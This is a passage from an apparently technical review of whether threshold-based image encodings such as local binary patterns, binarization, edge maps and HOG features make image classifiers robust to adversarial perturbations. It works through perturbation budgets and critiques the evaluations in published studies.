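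An attacker may be able to flip each of two bits separately but not both at once. Suppose one neighbour is 15 levels brighter than the centre and another is 15 levels darker. The attacker must raise the centre by 8 to flip the first bit, but lower it by at least 7 to flip the second. In a single patch, a chosen set of vulnerable bits can flip together if the brightest neighbour that must fall below the centre is less than 2ε brighter than the darkest one that must rise to at least the centre's level. In the worked patch, these two neighbours are 125 and 118, 7 levels apart, so the attacker can produce any of the 32 combinations of the five vulnerable bits. The attacker cannot change the other three bits, and a proof of robustness can build on such bits.

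### From one patch to a whole image

Each pixel not on the border is the centre of one patch and a neighbour in eight others, so the attacker cannot set each code in an image independently. Some combinations of codes are impossible however large the perturbation, such as those that would require two adjacent pixels to each be darker than the other.

There is an efficient way to decide whether an attacker can reach a given set of codes. The argument is a derivation made here, not a published result about LBP, but it uses only a standard method for systems of difference constraints. Write $x_i$ for the original pixels, $x'_i$ for the altered ones and $z$ for a reference point with the value 0. In whole grey levels, the requirements are:

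- for a bit of 1, $x'_c - x'_p \le 0$;
- for a bit of 0, $x'_p - x'_c \le -1$;
- for the budget, $x'_i - z \le x_i + \varepsilon$ and $z - x'_i \le \varepsilon - x_i$.

The limits at black and white have the same form as the budget, so every requirement can be written as $u - v \le w$, where $u$ and $v$ are unknowns and $w$ is a number. Each requirement corresponds to an arrow of length $w$ from $v$ to $u$. Adding the requirements around any loop of arrows cancels the unknowns and leaves 0 ≤ the total length of the loop. If a loop has negative total length, the requirements contradict each other and no allowed perturbation can produce the codes. Otherwise, the lengths of the shortest paths from $z$ to the pixels satisfy every requirement, so they are the grey values of a successful attack.

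An attacker with ε = 8 can reverse the order of a row of pixels with values 100, 105 and 110, for example by changing them to 107, 105 and 103. If the row has a fourth pixel at 115, the attacker can still flip any adjacent pair on its own, since the two values differ by only 5, but can no longer reverse the whole row. The first pixel can be at most 108, and each pixel after it must be at least 1 lower than the one before, so the fourth would have to be 105 or less, but it can't go below 107. In the graph, this is a loop of length 108 − 3 − 107 = −2.

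The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths with negative lengths, finds either the attacked image or a loop of contradictory requirements. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has 7,200 requirements from the bits of its 900 interior pixels and 2,048 from the budget limits. The algorithm needs fewer than ten million elementary steps, which a computer completes almost at once. In the circular LBP, each interpolated neighbour is a weighted average of several pixels, so the requirements are still linear but no longer simple differences, and solving them takes linear programming instead of a shortest-path algorithm.

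However, the method only tests a set of codes the attacker has already chosen. It does not find codes that fool the classifier, and there are far too many sets to try them all.

### Faint patterns get full-strength codes

Flat areas are the easiest to attack because every bit there can flip, and ε = 8 lets the attacker set each pixel to any of 17 grey levels.

An attacker can squeeze the 256 grey levels of any photograph into these 17 and draw the result on a flat grey background. Apart from the rounding, this is a monotone transformation. Pixels that differ by 16 levels or more in the photograph keep their order, and closer ones at worst become equal. The faint copy therefore receives nearly the same LBP codes as the original. A classifier that uses this invariance to recognise objects in poor light can therefore also recognise an object that the attacker has drawn almost invisibly.

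Strong edges resist this because bits across a step of more than 16 levels cannot flip. The codes are most vulnerable in smooth areas such as sky, walls or skin.

The obvious fix is to add a dead zone, so that small differences score 0. In a local ternary pattern with a dead zone of half-width $t$, a score of 0 is safe when $|d| + 2\varepsilon < t$, and a score of +1 or −1 is safe when $|d| \ge t + 2\varepsilon$. With the half-width of 5 used earlier, no score of 0 is safe against a budget of 8. With a half-width of 20, flat areas and differences of up to 3 levels are safe, but the scores of differences from 4 to 35 levels can change. The dead zone moves the vulnerable band away from zero without removing it, and the encoding is no longer invariant to contrast.

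### Ranks jump, but order statistics don't

Ranks have the same weakness as bits. Raising the centre of a flat patch by one grey level changes the centre's rank from 0 to the maximum of 8. The centre of the patch above has rank 3, and an attacker with ε = 8 can change that to any value from 1 to 6.

An order statistic is the value at a given position after sorting, such as the minimum, median or maximum, whereas a rank is the position of a given pixel. If an attack changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, it changes no order statistic by more than $\varepsilon$. If the $k$-th largest value is $v$ before the attack, at least $k$ pixels have values of at least $v$. Those pixels still have values of at least $v - \varepsilon$ afterwards, so the new $k$-th largest value is also at least $v - \varepsilon$. A symmetric argument shows that it is at most $v + \varepsilon$.

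The median of the nine pixels in the worked patch is 121. The attack that flipped five bits moved the median only to 122, and no attack with ε = 8 can move it outside the range from 113 to 129.

The median is not invariant to monotone transformations, though. If a gamma curve darkens the pixels, it darkens the median in the same way. This loss is unavoidable because, as the previous section showed, a continuous comparison of two pixels can be exactly invariant to contrast only if it is constant. But the median has an ordinary gradient, with slope 1 for the pixel in the middle position and 0 for the others, so it does not cause gradient masking.

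A network with bounded inputs can still be fragile if later layers magnify small changes. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by presenting SortNet, a network in which no value can move by more than the largest change to any pixel. Each unit adds an offset to its inputs, applies a simple function such as the absolute value, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum in which the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no class score can move by more than ε either, so the predicted class cannot change when the highest score leads the second by more than 2ε.

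Sorting is essential to this design. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with the same bound, but built only from weighted sums and functions of single values, cannot approximate any order statistic well. For $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, its error is at least $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$ on some input. For nine pixels this is 0.44, hardly better than the maximum error of 0.5 from always answering one half.

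On CIFAR-10, SortNet has a proven robust accuracy of 56.94% at ε = 2/255 and 40.39% at ε = 8/255. The second figure is a proven lower bound, and it is well below the RobustBench record of 73.71%, which is a measured upper bound. Sorting can therefore support a guarantee against small perturbations, provided the network keeps the sorted values and not just their order.

### Rounding works when the pixels are already near black or white

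Fixed thresholds can instead remove a perturbation completely if few pixels lie near a threshold. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies defences that replace each pixel with the nearest value in a short list. If the list contains only black and white, this is binarization. Chen and colleagues note that their argument also applies to thermometer encoding, which rounds pixels in much the same way.

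Binarization suits MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Attacks on MNIST are usually allowed to change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than on CIFAR-10. With a threshold at 0.5, pixels below 0.2 or above 0.8 cannot cross it. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1, so an attack can push only a small share across the threshold.

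Chen and colleagues attacked their models using backward-pass substitution. The table shows their results when they placed two-level rounding in front of networks they had not retrained for it. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Images and budget | Training | Without rounding | With two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | standard | 99.17 / 0.00 | 98.76 / 75.39 |
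| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial | 98.40 / 92.72 | 98.18 / 97.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 91.18 / 0.00 | 77.18 / 38.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 86.26 / 71.53 | 82.68 / 66.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 95.01 / 4.20 | 38.30 / 18.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 87.25 / 45.50 | 74.59 / 34.30 |

Eykholt and colleagues report almost the same gain on MNIST, from 0% to 74.64%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, rounding helps the undefended network but harms the adversarially trained one, even though the perturbation budget is only a third as large as on MNIST.

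Training the networks on rounded images improves the CIFAR-10 figures. With two levels and standard training, robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 rises to 46.44%, and accuracy on unaltered images is 80.38%. So rounding gives some protection against very small perturbations, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly 15 points. The table below shows the results of adversarial training on rounded images at the usual budget of 8/255. Its second column, calculated from the spacing of the levels, gives the share of the 256 grey levels that are close enough to a threshold for a perturbation to push them across it.

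| Levels | Grey levels that can cross | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 78.35 | 38.32 |
| 8 | 44% | 87.24 | 46.89 |
| 16 | 94% | 87.65 | 47.18 |
| 32 | 100% | 87.60 | 47.13 |
| no rounding | – | 87.25 | 45.50 |

Rounding to two levels does worst, even though few grey levels are close enough to the only threshold to cross it. This is partly because the images lose so much detail, and partly because a pixel that crosses the threshold jumps from black to white, so a change of at most 8 levels becomes a change of 255. With 32 levels almost every pixel can cross a threshold, but each jump is only about 8 levels, and the rounding has little effect. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the allowed colours from the data. Their best result with 300 colours was 47.11%, again less than two points above the network without rounding.

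To explain these results, they group together all images that become identical after rounding. Their argument has three steps:

1. Near almost any image, a network with standard training has many tiny regions where its answer is different.
2. To preserve accuracy, the rounding must not merge images that look different, so the groups have to be small and many of them lie within the attacker's budget.
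3. At least one of these groups is then likely to receive a different answer, and the attacker only has to find it.

The number of groups within reach is the product, over all pixels, of the number of values each pixel can take. In the median MNIST image, 47 of the 784 pixels can change, which gives $2^{47}$, or about 140 trillion, groups. In the median CIFAR-10 image, with 300 allowed colours, there are about $300^{276}$ groups, a number with 684 digits.

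This makes failure on CIFAR-10 plausible but doesn't prove it. On MNIST, an attacker can reach 140 trillion groups in the median image, yet the adversarially trained network still withstood the attack on 97.32% of images. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how the network labels the groups as well as how many the attacker can reach. Adversarial training tries to remove the tiny regions assumed in the first step. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks that aren't already robust.

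If an image has few enough groups, checking them all can prove that it is safe. Chen and colleagues did this for 96.43% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, but for only 4.31% at ε = 0.3, because nearly all images then had too many groups to check.

MNIST's black background is ideal for a fixed threshold because its pixels are as far from 0.5 as they can be. The same background makes the LBP vulnerable, since it is flat and full of ties and near-ties, so a change of a few grey levels can flip every bit of a code. The success of binarization on MNIST is therefore not evidence that comparison codes would be robust on that dataset.

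### Perturbing the image or the code

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial robustness depends on how close pixels are to black or white, in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They pushed CIFAR-10 pixels towards the two extremes by increasing amounts and adversarially trained a network on each version. Full binarization raised robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 85.4% to 80.0%. Blurring MNIST digits lowered robust accuracy from 95.1% to as low as 83.1%.

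Ding and colleagues measured 79.7% robust accuracy when the attacker perturbed images after binarization. That figure would beat the record on RobustBench, but it does not describe a defence of ordinary photographs. In this setting, a black pixel can rise only to 8 and a white one can fall only to 247, so a network can undo the attack by rounding again. Chen and colleagues applied the same two-level rounding to CIFAR-10 but let the attacker act before it, and they measured 38.32% with the same budget. The networks and attack settings also differ between the two studies, but whether the attack comes before or after rounding probably explains most of the gap.

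The same caution applies to edge maps, which are also thresholded encodings. When Ding and colleagues replaced Fashion-MNIST images with edge maps, robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. However, their attacker perturbed the finished edge map, whereas a real attacker would perturb the original image and might create or erase edges.

### Too much invariance

Even a perfect threshold can cause a classifier to err by removing changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows this with a toy model for MNIST that binarizes its input and therefore withstands changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Within that limit, an attacker can fade the strokes of one digit and draw another in grey until people read the new digit. Binarization makes the altered image identical to the original, so the network still predicts the old digit with the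 same confidence.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this error more widely in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the network's answer stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. To make these images, they took a test digit, found the most similar digit of another class and moved the pixels towards it within the perturbation budget. One of the team also edited 50 digits by hand.

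Forty people then labelled the images, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.4, attacks succeeded for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. At ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, they succeeded for 21% and 26%, so some changes within that budget also alter what people see.

On the images that had changed class at ε = 0.4, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a model that binarizes its input, agreed only 8% of the time, although its robust accuracy was 60% under conventional attacks with the same budget. These percentages come from small sets of images, but the robust models did worse than the undefended one at both budgets.

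A network with mathematically proven robustness can also fail when a perturbation changes the label people would give an image. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but it was based on the assumption that the original label remained the right one.

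Their explanation is that a data set can contain features that are more robust than they should be. As an example, they suggest a thresholded feature, the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count helps to recognise an 8 in MNIST and barely changes under perturbations of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

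For photographs at the usual budget of ε = 8/255, this danger is probably small. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another. Both are at least three times that budget.

However, the LBP's invariance to contrast has no such limit. If two classes differ only in contrast, such as a faint stain and a dark one of the same shape, their codes are identical, so training cannot separate them.

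## What have tests with standard and transferred attacks reported?

Several research groups have added thresholds to convolutional networks and reported higher accuracy under attack. Ding, Zhao and colleagues ran thresholded edge maps alongside an ordinary network in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Through Feature Learning* (2023). They tested a revised version against more attacks in *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (2024). Sun, Li and Zhang used a soft threshold inside the network in *Extreme Value Preserving Networks* (2020). Others changed the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned images black and white in *Binary thresholding defense against adversarial attacks* (2021). Kishida and Nakayama replaced each pixel value with a learned string of bits in *Pixel to Binary Embedding Towards Robustness for CNNs* (2022).

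A high score means little if the attack had no usable gradient, so the table lists how each attack dealt with the threshold.

| Defence | Attacks | How the gradient passed the threshold | Transfer or query attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow binary feature module (2023) | FGSM | not stated | none |
| Binary edge feature branch (2024) | FGSM, PGD, C&W | set to zero, after a comparison with two substitutes | none |
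| Binary thresholding | PGD | not stated in the abstract | not stated in the abstract |
| Pixel to Binary Embedding | LS-PGA | by an attack designed for binary codes | none |
| Extreme Value Preserving Networks | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W | ordinary gradient, since the threshold is soft | transfer only |

C&W and DeepFool are gradient attacks that look for a small perturbation that changes the answer.

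### Edge maps beside an ordinary network

The shallow binary feature module of 2023 adds a path parallel to a network's usual layers. On this path, one to three layers filter the image for edges. The filter for horizontal edges has weights between 0 and 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle and weights between −1 and 0 in the bottom row, and training sets the exact values. Similar filters find vertical and diagonal edges. A threshold layer then outputs 1 wherever the result is at least a fraction $t$ of the highest value in its channel, and 0 elsewhere. The final classifier receives these bits together with the features from the usual layers.

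This threshold has an advantage over the LBP's because it lies far from zero. For example, if a single horizontal filter has six non-zero weights, all of size 1, with $t = 0.8$ and ε = 8, the attacker can change its output by at most 6 × 8 = 48. If the highest output in the image is 700, the threshold is 560, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.8 × 48 = 38.4. Outputs of 473 or less therefore stay at 0, and outputs of 647 or more stay at 1. Flat areas have outputs near zero, so their bits stay at 0, whereas every LBP bit there can flip.

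The attacker can still change the answer through the ordinary path, which has no threshold. The 2023 study attacked both paths together using FGSM with ε = 8/255. All figures are percentages.

| Images and network | Clean accuracy without / with the module | Accuracy under FGSM without / with the module |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 83.70 / 82.95 | 30.01 / 77.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 79.19 / 74.58 | 22.95 / 66.41 |
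| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 33.84 / 30.01 | 37.65 / 72.38 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet34 | 30.80 / 26.31 | 10.36 / 81.46 |
| Cats-and-Dogs, VGG16 | 80.10 / 83.17 | 7.64 / 10.95 |
| Cats-and-Dogs, ResNet34 | 78.30 / 73.80 | 1.35 / 2.69 |

Ding, Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of 35 points, but the gain is over 40 points on CIFAR-10 and at most about 3 on Cats-and-Dogs. They suggest the Cats-and-Dogs result may be poor because the images are larger, and memory limits forced them to shrink the feature maps more.

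The TinyImageNet figures can't be robust accuracies in the usual sense. One network reportedly classified 26.31% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 81.46% of the attacked ones. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to leave an image unaltered. A single FGSM step may correct an occasional mistake, but it is unlikely to correct this many. Perhaps the attack was run only on images that the network had already classified correctly, in which case the robust accuracy would be about 21%. Or perhaps it was run on training images, of which the network classified 98% correctly. The CIFAR-10 figures may have the same problem, although it can't be detected from the figures themselves.

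The results also depend strongly on the settings. On CIFAR-10, lowering $t$ from 0.8 to 0.4 in a ResNet34 with two edge layers reduced accuracy under attack from 64.19% to 17.19% and clean accuracy from 78.73% to 64.53%.

### What the revised version showed about the gradient

The 2024 version, called the binary edge feature branch, has nearly the same design. Its weights come before the threshold, so Ding, Zhao and colleagues trained them with a straight-through estimator. They then tested whether this estimator made the attack weaker, by running FGSM on the same networks with three different slopes for the threshold. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent:

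| Images and network | Straight-through slope | Sigmoid slope | Zero slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 64.24 | 44.93 | 44.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 23.35 | 14.87 | 14.88 |
| MNIST, VGG16 | 81.65 | 68.25 | 67.42 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet34 | 35.87 | 5.82 | 5.39 |

The networks are equally robust in all three columns, but their measured accuracy differs by up to 30 points. An attack with the straight-through slope would have greatly overstated the branch's robustness. The 2023 study may have used such an attack, which would help explain its much higher figures.

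A zero slope makes the attack stronger because it blocks the gradient through the branch and leaves only the accurate gradient through the ordinary path. The straight-through slope adds a mostly wrong contribution, because it treats every edge value as affecting its bit, even those far from the threshold. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so if the wrong contribution outweighs the accurate one, the pixel moves in the wrong direction.

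For the remaining tests they used the zero slope, so their attack had no gradient to guide it toward flipping bits in the branch. They point out that the binary edge maps of clean and attacked images are almost identical, and that in several examples no bits differ. Without that gradient, this shows little about how hard the bits are to flip. The same examples also show that an attack can succeed without flipping them. At ε = 16, the ResNet34 version misclassified the CIFAR-10 examples, although in most of them the edge map had not changed.

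The sigmoid slope was their only serious attempt to attack the branch itself. However, their formula, $1/(1 + e^{x - x_0})$, falls as $x$ increases, while the threshold it replaces rises. If they ran the formula as printed, the gradient through the branch had the wrong sign.

With the zero slope, the gains are much smaller than those reported in 2023. On CIFAR-10, PGD removes most of the remaining gain. On MNIST and TinyImageNet, the gains under PGD are about as large as under FGSM, but accuracy stays below 16% even with the branch. PGD took eight steps of 2 grey levels with ε = 8, except on MNIST, where it used steps of 20 levels with ε = 80.

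| Images and network | Under FGSM without / with the branch | Under PGD without / with the branch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 28.59 / 45.60 | 1.93 / 8.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 7.82 / 14.88 | 0.47 / 1.01 |
| MNIST, VGG16 | 56.54 / 67.42 | 3.63 / 15.53 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 27.39 / 31.93 | 4.03 / 9.18 |

These are the best of five runs, so a difference such as that between 0.47% and 1.01% means very little. The C&W figures have no percentage sign and range from 0.02 to 7.03. The study labels them as accuracies, but they could be perturbation sizes.

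The branch's MNIST result can be roughly compared with that of Chen and colleagues' two-level rounding. Rounding gave an undefended network 75.39% accuracy at ε = 0.3, while the branch reached only 15.53% at 80/255, nearly the same budget. The attacks and networks differ, but much of the gap is probably because the network receives only thresholded pixels with rounding, while with the branch it also receives the raw pixels.

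The edge filters, rather than the threshold, may be the main cause of the gain on CIFAR-10. When Ding, Zhao and colleagues removed the threshold from the VGG16 version and kept the edge filters, accuracy under FGSM was still 40.55%, so the filters account for about 12 of the 17 points gained. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, removing the threshold did more harm, lowering accuracy from 59.28% to 48.70%, which is below the 57.77% of the network without any branch.

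### Replacing the pixels with bits

Wang and colleagues chose binarization after comparing the feature maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They concluded that the adversarially trained networks' convolutional layers effectively apply a binary threshold, and that thresholding the image directly would avoid the need for adversarial training. On MNIST, their defence was 99.0% accurate on clean images and 91.2% accurate under a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model. They describe this result as slightly better than that of adversarial training.

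The abstract gives neither ε nor the slope the attack used for the threshold. The 91.2% is plausible because it lies between Chen and colleagues' MNIST results for two-level rounding with standard training and with adversarial training, but a weak attack could also have produced it. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained new networks on binarized images and found them less robust than adversarially trained ones. The case for binarization on those datasets is that it takes less computing time than adversarial training.

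Pixel to Binary Embedding (P2BE) keeps more detail by giving each of the 256 pixel values its own string of 64 bits. The bits are learned during training, so they need not follow the order of the values. Thermometer encoding is the special case in which each bit switches once as the value rises. One-hot encoding, another fixed scheme, divides the range into intervals and sets only the bit for the interval that contains the pixel's value.

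P2BE starts with a random 64-bit code for each pixel value, so an attacker could initially change about half the bits by altering a pixel by one level. Kishida and Nakayama therefore add a penalty during training that makes neighbouring values have similar codes. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 88.0% to 84.3% and raised accuracy under attack from 40.7% to 54.7%.

The attack was LS-PGA, which accounts for the binary code instead of relying on an ordinary gradient. Kishida and Nakayama found that the originally described step size of 0.031 was too small for the attack to converge on the CIFAR images. When they raised it to 1.0, one-hot and thermometer encoding did much worse than their inventors had reported, even without later adaptive attacks. The table converts Kishida and Nakayama's error rates into accuracies and shows the better of two adversarial training methods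 for each encoding.

| Encoding | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | CIFAR-100, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 83.7 / 47.9 | 58.3 / 24.8 |
| Thermometer | 84.0 / 52.0 | 57.3 / 27.0 |
| P2BE | 84.3 / 54.7 | 57.8 / 28.5 |

P2BE leads thermometer encoding by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, but the study doesn't give ε. All the networks in the table had adversarial training, which may account for most of their robustness. The study didn't attack an adversarially trained network that receives ordinary pixels, so the comparison shows only which binary code did best. One of the two adversarial training methods, training on attacked images alone, failed altogether with P2BE.

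### A soft threshold under stronger attacks

Extreme Value Preserving Networks (EVPNets) borrow from SIFT, a hand-designed method that finds distinctive points in an image by comparing differently blurred copies. Sun and colleagues changed an ordinary network in three ways:

1. They apply the same learned filter twice in a row and subtract successive results, in imitation of SIFT's differences between blurred images.
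2. A soft threshold then replaces a value $x$ by $|x| - \theta$ if $|x|$ is at least θ, and by 0 otherwise. Training sets θ.
3. Near the output, a normalization layer measures the overall strength of each channel and divides by the total, which removes the effect of contrast on these features.

With θ = 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 0.8 becomes 0.3. The output doesn't jump at the threshold, and the slope beyond the threshold is 1 or −1. Attacks can therefore use the ordinary gradient, although the slope is zero for small values. The network also keeps the sizes of large values, so it isn't thresholded in the strict sense.

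Sun and colleagues used a wider range of attacks than any of the other groups. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a small network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary network | EVPNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.68 | 92.85 |
| FGSM | 24.23 | 66.21 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 1 level | 3.03 | 41.06 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 2 levels | 0.00 | 12.19 |
| PGD, 40 steps of 2 levels | 0.00 | 6.84 |
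| C&W | 0.57 | 6.78 |
| FGSM images transferred from VGG-16 | 78.32 | 79.31 |

The design gains 42 points under FGSM but only about 7 under 40 steps of PGD. Doubling the step size from 1 to 2 levels lowers the EVPNet's accuracy by 29 points. A result such as the 77.44% of the shallow binary feature module is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since that study used only FGSM.

Both networks classify nearly four out of five transferred images correctly, with the EVPNet ahead by one point. The transfer attack doesn't use the target's gradient, so gradient masking can't weaken it. But an attack that leaves accuracy this high is weak, so the result is little evidence of how either network would perform against a stronger one.

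On its own, the soft threshold did not improve the ordinary network's accuracy, which stayed at 25.37% under FGSM and at zero under PGD with 2-level steps. The normalization layer alone raised accuracy under FGSM to 40.66%. The threshold helped only when added to the other two changes, raising accuracy under ten 2-level PGD steps from 6.37% to 12.19%.

With adversarial training, the whole design raised accuracy under forty PGD steps from 34.84% to 36.94%. In a larger network the gain was smaller, from 39.90% to 40.80%, but clean accuracy also rose, from 86.86% to 90.13%. These improvements are modest, but the rise in clean accuracy can't be an artefact of the attack. Without adversarial training, the ResNet50 version of the design kept 8.30% accuracy on ImageNet under ten PGD steps, compared with 0.23% for an ordinary ResNet50.

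### Transfer to hand-designed features

Classifiers such as nearest-neighbour search and decision trees have no gradient for an attack to use. Their users might expect hand-designed features, such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), to protect them further. HOG measures the direction and strength of the brightness change at each pixel, adds up the strengths in each of a few direction bins over small cells, and normalizes the sums over blocks of cells. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the brightness differences, and the normalization largely removes a linear change of contrast. Unlike the LBP, HOG uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs, so it isn't invariant to every monotone transformation.

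Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They attacked a VGG16 network with CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels, then extracted HOG features from the attacked images and gave only those features to four classical classifiers and a small neural network. They tried eight combinations of HOG settings and budget and reported accuracy losses of 16.6% to 59.1% under FGSM at ε = 4/255.

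These losses are relative, not percentage points:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Losses ranged from 11.9 points for a nearest-neighbour classifier (71.6% to 59.7%) to 46.1 points for a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved decision boundary (78.0% to 31.9%). At ε = 8/255, the largest relative loss was 82.3%.

A more serious problem with the clean accuracies is that Hsain and colleagues trained the classifiers on the full set of images and then tested them on the same images. A nearest-neighbour classifier does well on such a test because every image is its own nearest neighbour. Hsain and colleagues argue that only the drop in accuracy matters, not the absolute accuracy, but part of the drop may be the loss of this memorized match. This can be checked against the study's cross-validated accuracies, which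 were measured on images held out from training. The table shows them for one of the HOG settings, in per cent, where guessing would give 10%.

| Classifier | Held-out images, clean | Training images, clean | Training images, FGSM at 4/255 | Training images, FGSM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved SVM | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 13.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 |
| Linear SVM | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 17.7 |
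| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 14.9 |

At ε = 4/255, the curved SVM was about as accurate on attacked training images as on clean held-out images, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on the attacked training images. Their relative losses of 58% and 44% may therefore mostly reflect memorization. The linear SVM gives better evidence because it hardly memorized anything. It lost about a third of its accuracy at 4/255 and more than half at 8/255, where all four classifiers fell well below their held-out accuracy. So HOG features don't stop transferred attacks, but the range of 17–59% is a poor measure of how much damage those attacks do.

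FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 40 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD adapts too closely to VGG16, so less of its effect carries over to other classifiers. A simpler possible explanation is that the FGSM perturbation is larger overall, because FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, whereas PGD often leaves pixels closer to their original values. The study doesn't include a test with random noise of the same size, which would help to separate these explanations.

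The size of the perturbations is in doubt. Hsain and colleagues report that the original and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 at ε = 8/255, where 1 means the pixel values are proportional. Changing each pixel by at most 8 levels can lower the similarity that far only if the image is almost black, with a root-mean-square pixel value of about 14 out of 255 or less. Either they calculated the similarity from something other than the pixel values, or the perturbations were larger than stated.

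### Systems that combine several kinds of features

Some earlier studies reported gains from hand-designed features. Hsain and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw that combined HOG with SIFT to tell cats from dogs. Under a strong FGSM attack, it reached 81.06%, compared with 70.38% for a VGG network. Hsain and colleagues credit the result to the combination of features and the system's architecture, not to HOG itself.

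A later version distinguishes 200 species of birds. In *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023) combined twelve deep networks with twelve random forests, which are groups of decision trees. Some of these models classify the whole bird and others its parts. The researchers computed the attacked images on a ResNet50, the type of network their deep models are based on, rather than on the complete system, so this was a transfer attack on the system as a whole.

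Under the weaker of two iterative attacks, the combined system classified 61.17% of images correctly, against 13.06% for ResNet50, but the comparison is unequal because the attack targeted ResNet50 directly. VGG and AlexNet, which also received transferred images, kept 84% and 82% of their clean accuracy, while the combined system kept 80%. Under FGSM with ε = 50/255, the combined system kept 54% of its clean accuracy, against 45% for AlexNet, the best of the other networks. But the combined system also learned from labels for the birds' parts, and the study doesn't separate the effect of those labels from that of HOG and SIFT.

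The stated settings of the iterative attacks are also inconsistent. Ten steps of 1 grey level can move a pixel by at most 10 levels, so budgets of 18 and 50 should give the same attack, but ResNet50's accuracy was 13.06% with a budget of 18 and 5.03% with a budget of 50.

In *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* (2021), Lal, Rehman and colleagues included LBP features in a system for grading diabetic eye disease. They flipped and rotated 1,000 photographs of retinas, in three grades of severity, to make a set of 6,497. Their defence used adversarial training and combined LBP, HOG and a third texture descriptor with features from a deep network, DarkNet-53. They report 99% accuracy on images altered by FGSM, DeepFool or speckle noise, which multiplies pixel values by random amounts.

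This result is not evidence that the LBP made the system robust, because the LBP was only one of four kinds of features and the defence also included adversarial training. Hsain and colleagues attribute the result mainly to adversarial training and the deep features. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-image classifiers, objects that the FGSM and speckle-noise perturbations are visible at first glance. Speckle noise is also random, so resisting it doesn't show that a system can resist a perturbation chosen to fool it.

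### No direct test of the LBP networks

A brief search found no test of LBPNet, LBCNN or pixel difference networks against adversarial changes to the image. Researchers have attacked LBPNet by flipping bits in the memory that stores the model, but this damages the network and leaves the image unchanged.

Some of the missing tests would be easier to run than others. PGD could attack the LBCNN of Juefei-Xu and colleagues and the standard pixel difference networks through their ordinary gradients, since neither design keeps the hard threshold. LBPNet would be harder to test because its comparisons have zero slope. An attack that uses this slope would get gradients only from the raw pixel values that bypass the comparisons, so it would not be optimized to flip the codes.

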